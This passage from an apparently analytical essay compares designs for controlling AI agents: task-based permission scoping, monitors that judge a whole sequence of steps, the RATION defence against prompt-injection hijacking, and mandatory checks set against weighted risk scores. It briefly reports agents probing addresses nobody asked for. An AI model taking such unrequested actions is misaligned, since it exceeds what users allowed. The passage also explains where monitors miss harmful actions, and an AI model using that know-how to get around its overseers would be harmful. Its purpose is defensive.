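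A company also needs to be able to check the overrides. In Virginia, the recommendation was a ticked box on a form, and judges could ignore it without giving a reason. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, notes that Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score, and that this pattern came to light only when researchers analysed the cases together. Lumbroso proposes recording, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it. Unlike a bare "approved", an approval that reads "allowed because this morning's backup is complete" gives an auditor something to check. People can invent reasons to satisfy a form, though, and Lumbroso does not claim that written reasons would have narrowed the gap in Virginia.

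### Narrower permissions for each task

When people can review only a little, one way to leave them less to review is to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on invented tasks for a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Before the agent started each task, a small language model read the task description and predicted which permissions the agent would need.

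Noyan weighted the 15 permissions by risk and measured what share of the total weight the system withheld. Limits for each department withheld 27.9%, and adding the model that read the task raised this to 84.4%. But a system that granted nothing would score 100%, so the figure means little unless we also know how often tasks lost permissions they needed. In the test, 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a limit of under 10% for real use, and no version met it.

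The system also had rules against risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. These rules added nothing while the task-reading model was working. Without it, they applied to everything a department was allowed to do and blocked 57 legitimate tasks, only one of which would have used both permissions. Rules about combinations work better if something monitors which permissions the agent actually uses.

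### Judging the whole sequence

Kaptein and colleagues propose a system that combines profiles and action monitoring in two phases. When a company registers an agent, the system checks requirements that depend only on the agent's identity, such as whether it has a named owner and a stated purpose. It also stores a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition, and recomputes it before each task. If someone has changed the prompt or added a tool, the new hash won't match and the agent has to register again. This would catch some of the changes that make a profile out of date.

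During the task, the system evaluates each proposed step in light of the earlier ones. For most rules, it can track the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken, instead of rereading the full history each time. An email to an outsider could score 0 if the agent has read only public pages and close to 1 if it has opened restricted files. Human approval is also a step in the sequence, and a rule determines when it is required.

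In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that keeps running totals. Their work was done mainly at the AI company Perplexity and focuses on agents that attackers try to hijack. Before the task, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend in total. It also finds records of similar past tasks, which determine what tools the agent may use and how much activity is normal. The usual activity threshold is the 95th percentile of past runs, so 5% of those runs exceeded it. Ordinary code then checks every tool call. It blocks calls that break a stated limit or use an unlisted tool, and when activity is unusually high, it holds the call and tells the agent to reconsider.

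On the hardest of four benchmarks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks when it wasn't under attack. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The defence also helped when there was no attacker. In one set of tests, a missing web page led agents to do something unsafe, such as probing addresses nobody had asked for, in 83.3% of runs without the defence and in none with it.

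In the two settings where Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time, limits taken from the user's request accounted for 77% and 85% of the total reduction in successful attacks, and records of past tasks accounted for the rest. A vague request such as "clean up old branches" would therefore weaken the system, because it contains no limits to extract.

The monitor also raises an activity ceiling by half each time it intervenes, to avoid repeated interruptions. An agent held at 10 changes would next be held at 15, then at 22 or 23, then at about 34. A cap meant to limit losses, such as a daily refund total, should not rise this way.

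### Checks that nothing can offset

A system that combines several signals can add them up or require some of them to pass. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues for mandatory checks in a "runtime assurance contract". If any of these checks fails or its result is unknown, the agent is not allowed to act, however good the other signals look.

Zabolotnii compared this with a weighted score for a coding agent that proposes to write a file. Three detectors each return 1 if they find a problem and 0 otherwise, and the system refuses when

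0.45*a* + 0.30*b* + 0.25*c* ≥ 0.6

No single problem can raise the score to 0.6, so an action that fails one check still passes if the other two are clean. With these weights, taken from a vendor's published example, the score let through 56 of the 63 cases it should have blocked and all 24 that should have gone to a person. The contract let through none of these cases, but Zabolotnii had already used them to improve its detectors.

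The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because lowering the cutoff to 0.05 made the weighted score agree with the contract on every case. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals like these, the two methods always agree if the cutoff is no higher than the smallest weight, since any single problem is then enough for a refusal. Neither method can catch a problem that all the detectors miss. When a model from another vendor wrote 79 new harmful cases without access to the detectors, both methods let the same 35 through. Some of the 35 were debatable, but even excluding those, the miss rate was about a quarter.

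Mandatory checks can conflict with the cost rule, which lets a good profile offset an alert, but the conflict almost disappears when the harm is severe. If harm is 10 times as bad as a wrongful block, the company would ignore alerts on its safest model under the cost rule. If harm is 1,000 times as bad, a profile could offset an alert only if fewer than about 1 in 210,000 of the model's calls were harmful. By the 3/*n* rule, establishing that would take over 600,000 clean tests, and few companies will ever have such a record. In practice, then, no profile is good enough to offset an alert for severe harm, and a mandatory check leads to the same decision with less arithmetic.

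The contract also has sensible rules for human approval. Each approval covers one exact version of an action, so an agent that changes the command has to ask again. If no qualified reviewer is free before the deadline, the system postpones the action or stops, and never approves it by default. All of Zabolotnii's tests used invented cases. Only one test compared the contract with a conventional system that had the same features, and the two performed identically.

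### A ceiling and a monitor

The four designs divide the work in a similar way:

| | Set before the task | Decided during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan | The department's limits and the permissions the task needs | Nothing, in the version tested |
| Kaptein and colleagues | Whether the agent has an owner, a purpose and an unchanged definition | Whether the next step is acceptable after the earlier ones |
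| Du and colleagues | Limits from the request and from similar past tasks | Whether each call, and the running total, stays within them |
| Zabolotnii | Which components may do which work, and which checks are mandatory | Whether every mandatory check passes |

An operator can set an agent's limits from what is known beforehand and have a monitor decide which actions to allow within them. The model's profile can help set those limits and determine how closely people check the agent's work. Suppose a shop lets agents issue refunds. A model with a long, clean record might be allowed $50 a refund and $1,000 a day, with random audits of its logs. A new model might start at $20 a refund and $200 a day, with a person reading every alert. Neither could change a customer's bank details. The monitor would compare each refund with what the customer had asked for. If it missed a whole afternoon of wrongful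 refunds by the new model, the daily limit would keep the shop's loss to at most $200.

The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. Noyan, and Du and colleagues, measured limits that came from the department, the task or the user's request. None of the four papers measured how much decisions improve when the system also factors in which model is acting.

### Objections to combining them

Checking both a model's profile and its actions costs more than checking only one. The system that Du and colleagues built used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent in one set of tests, and a rival defence used more than two and a half times as many. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on the model. Suppose it costs 1 cent to check a call and $1 to deal with a false alarm. For the model that does harm in 1 of 10,000 calls, the monitor with a 17% miss rate would cost about $170 for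 each harmful call it stopped. For a model that does harm once in a million calls, it would cost about $17,000. A company might reasonably monitor the safer model only where a mistake would be very expensive.

Checks also take time. In benchmarks Noyan cites, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, takes 0.6 to 1 second to produce its first word. An agent that waited that long before each of 1,000 calls would lose 10 to 17 minutes. Du and colleagues avoid most of this delay by using a language model only before the task begins. Waiting for a person takes far longer, and Zabolotnii warns that a system that stops whenever it is unsure can do harm, for example by delaying medical care. Where a wrongful block is that harmful, the cutoff for blocking should be higher.

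A company that combines profiles with monitoring can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose it knows that one model does harm ten times as often as another, so it multiplies the odds of harm by ten when that model sets off an alert. Its estimate of the chance that the alert is right rises from 2% to 17%. If the monitor had already raised its risk score tenfold for the same reason, the company's estimate would be 68%, which is too high. The company can avoid this by hiding the model's name from the monitor, or by giving the monitor the profile and not adjusting its score afterward.

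Rules can double-count too. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from separate rules as

risk of any violation = 1 − (1 − risk under rule 1) × (1 − risk under rule 2) × …

If two rules each assign an email a 50% risk, the combined risk is 75% if the rules detect unrelated problems. If both rules were triggered by the same database read, the risk is still 50%.

The last objection is that nobody revisits the thresholds. In the earlier example, cancelling the backup lowers the right cutoff for deletions from 9% to 0.1%, but triggers no alert. Noyan points out that a provider can update the model behind a permission classifier without telling its customers, which may shift the balance between granting too much and too little. Users also tend to loosen limits and not tighten them again. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting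 some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Tying each threshold to the facts behind it would help, because cancelling a backup or changing a model would then automatically suspend the permissions that depended on that backup or model. A company can give permissions an expiry date to account for changes that no system records. Managers may renew permissions out of habit too, particularly if one manager has 200 to renew in an afternoon.
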